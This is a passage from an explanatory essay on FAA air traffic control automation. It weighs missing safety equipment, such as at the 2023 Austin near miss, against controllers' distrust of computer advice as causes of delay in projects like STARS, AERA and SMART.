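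Missing equipment has also contributed to a near disaster. In February 2023, a FedEx aircraft came within 150 to 170 feet of a Southwest flight with 128 people on board in fog at Austin, Texas. Controllers had cleared one to land and the other to take off on the same runway. The NTSB attributed the near miss partly to the lack of equipment that could have warned the controllers, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2025). The case is good evidence that going without automation can be dangerous, but not that distrust kept the equipment out of Austin.

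The FAA can deploy a simple tool quickly. In March 2024 it launched a system that alerts controllers when an aircraft is lined up with the wrong runway, and by January 2025 the system was working at 77 airports. Controllers can easily check such a warning by looking at the aircraft, and they still decide what to do.

Whether waiting is safer depends on how long it takes and what testing is likely to reveal. Suppose a tool would prevent two serious incidents a year but has a 10 percent chance of containing a fault that would cause 15 before anyone corrected it, for an expected harm of 1.5 incidents. Even if testing were certain to find the fault, a year of it would do more harm than good, because the tool could have prevented two incidents in that time. Six months of testing would be worthwhile, because it would allow only one. These numbers are invented, but to defend either a quick launch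 or a long delay, the FAA would need similar estimates that count both the faults of new software and those of old equipment.

### Which episodes distrust explains

Controllers' distrust of computers' advice explains very little of the delay in the FAA's most expensive projects. The Advanced Automation System failed because its software did not work, windows in STARS covered aircraft on the screen, and the spacing software for Reagan National lacked money. All three problems would have existed even if controllers had trusted the advice completely.

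Distrust better explains the lack of software that tells controllers how to resolve conflicts. The controllers who tested such a program for the FAA in 1992 distrusted it after hours of use, and the conflict probe that later entered service offers no solutions. The FAA may have had other reasons for leaving solutions out, but in this case the controllers doubted the advice itself.

Distrust is probably also one reason the FAA never returned to AERA's automatic clearances. Concern about who would take over after a failure, and perhaps about jobs, would have discouraged it too. The reasons overlap again in the dispute over SMART. NATCA's main complaint is that it had no part in the work, the dispatchers want to protect their role, and lawmakers want to see the test results. Publishing those results would answer the lawmakers, but it would not give controllers a say in the design or reassure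 dispatchers about their jobs.
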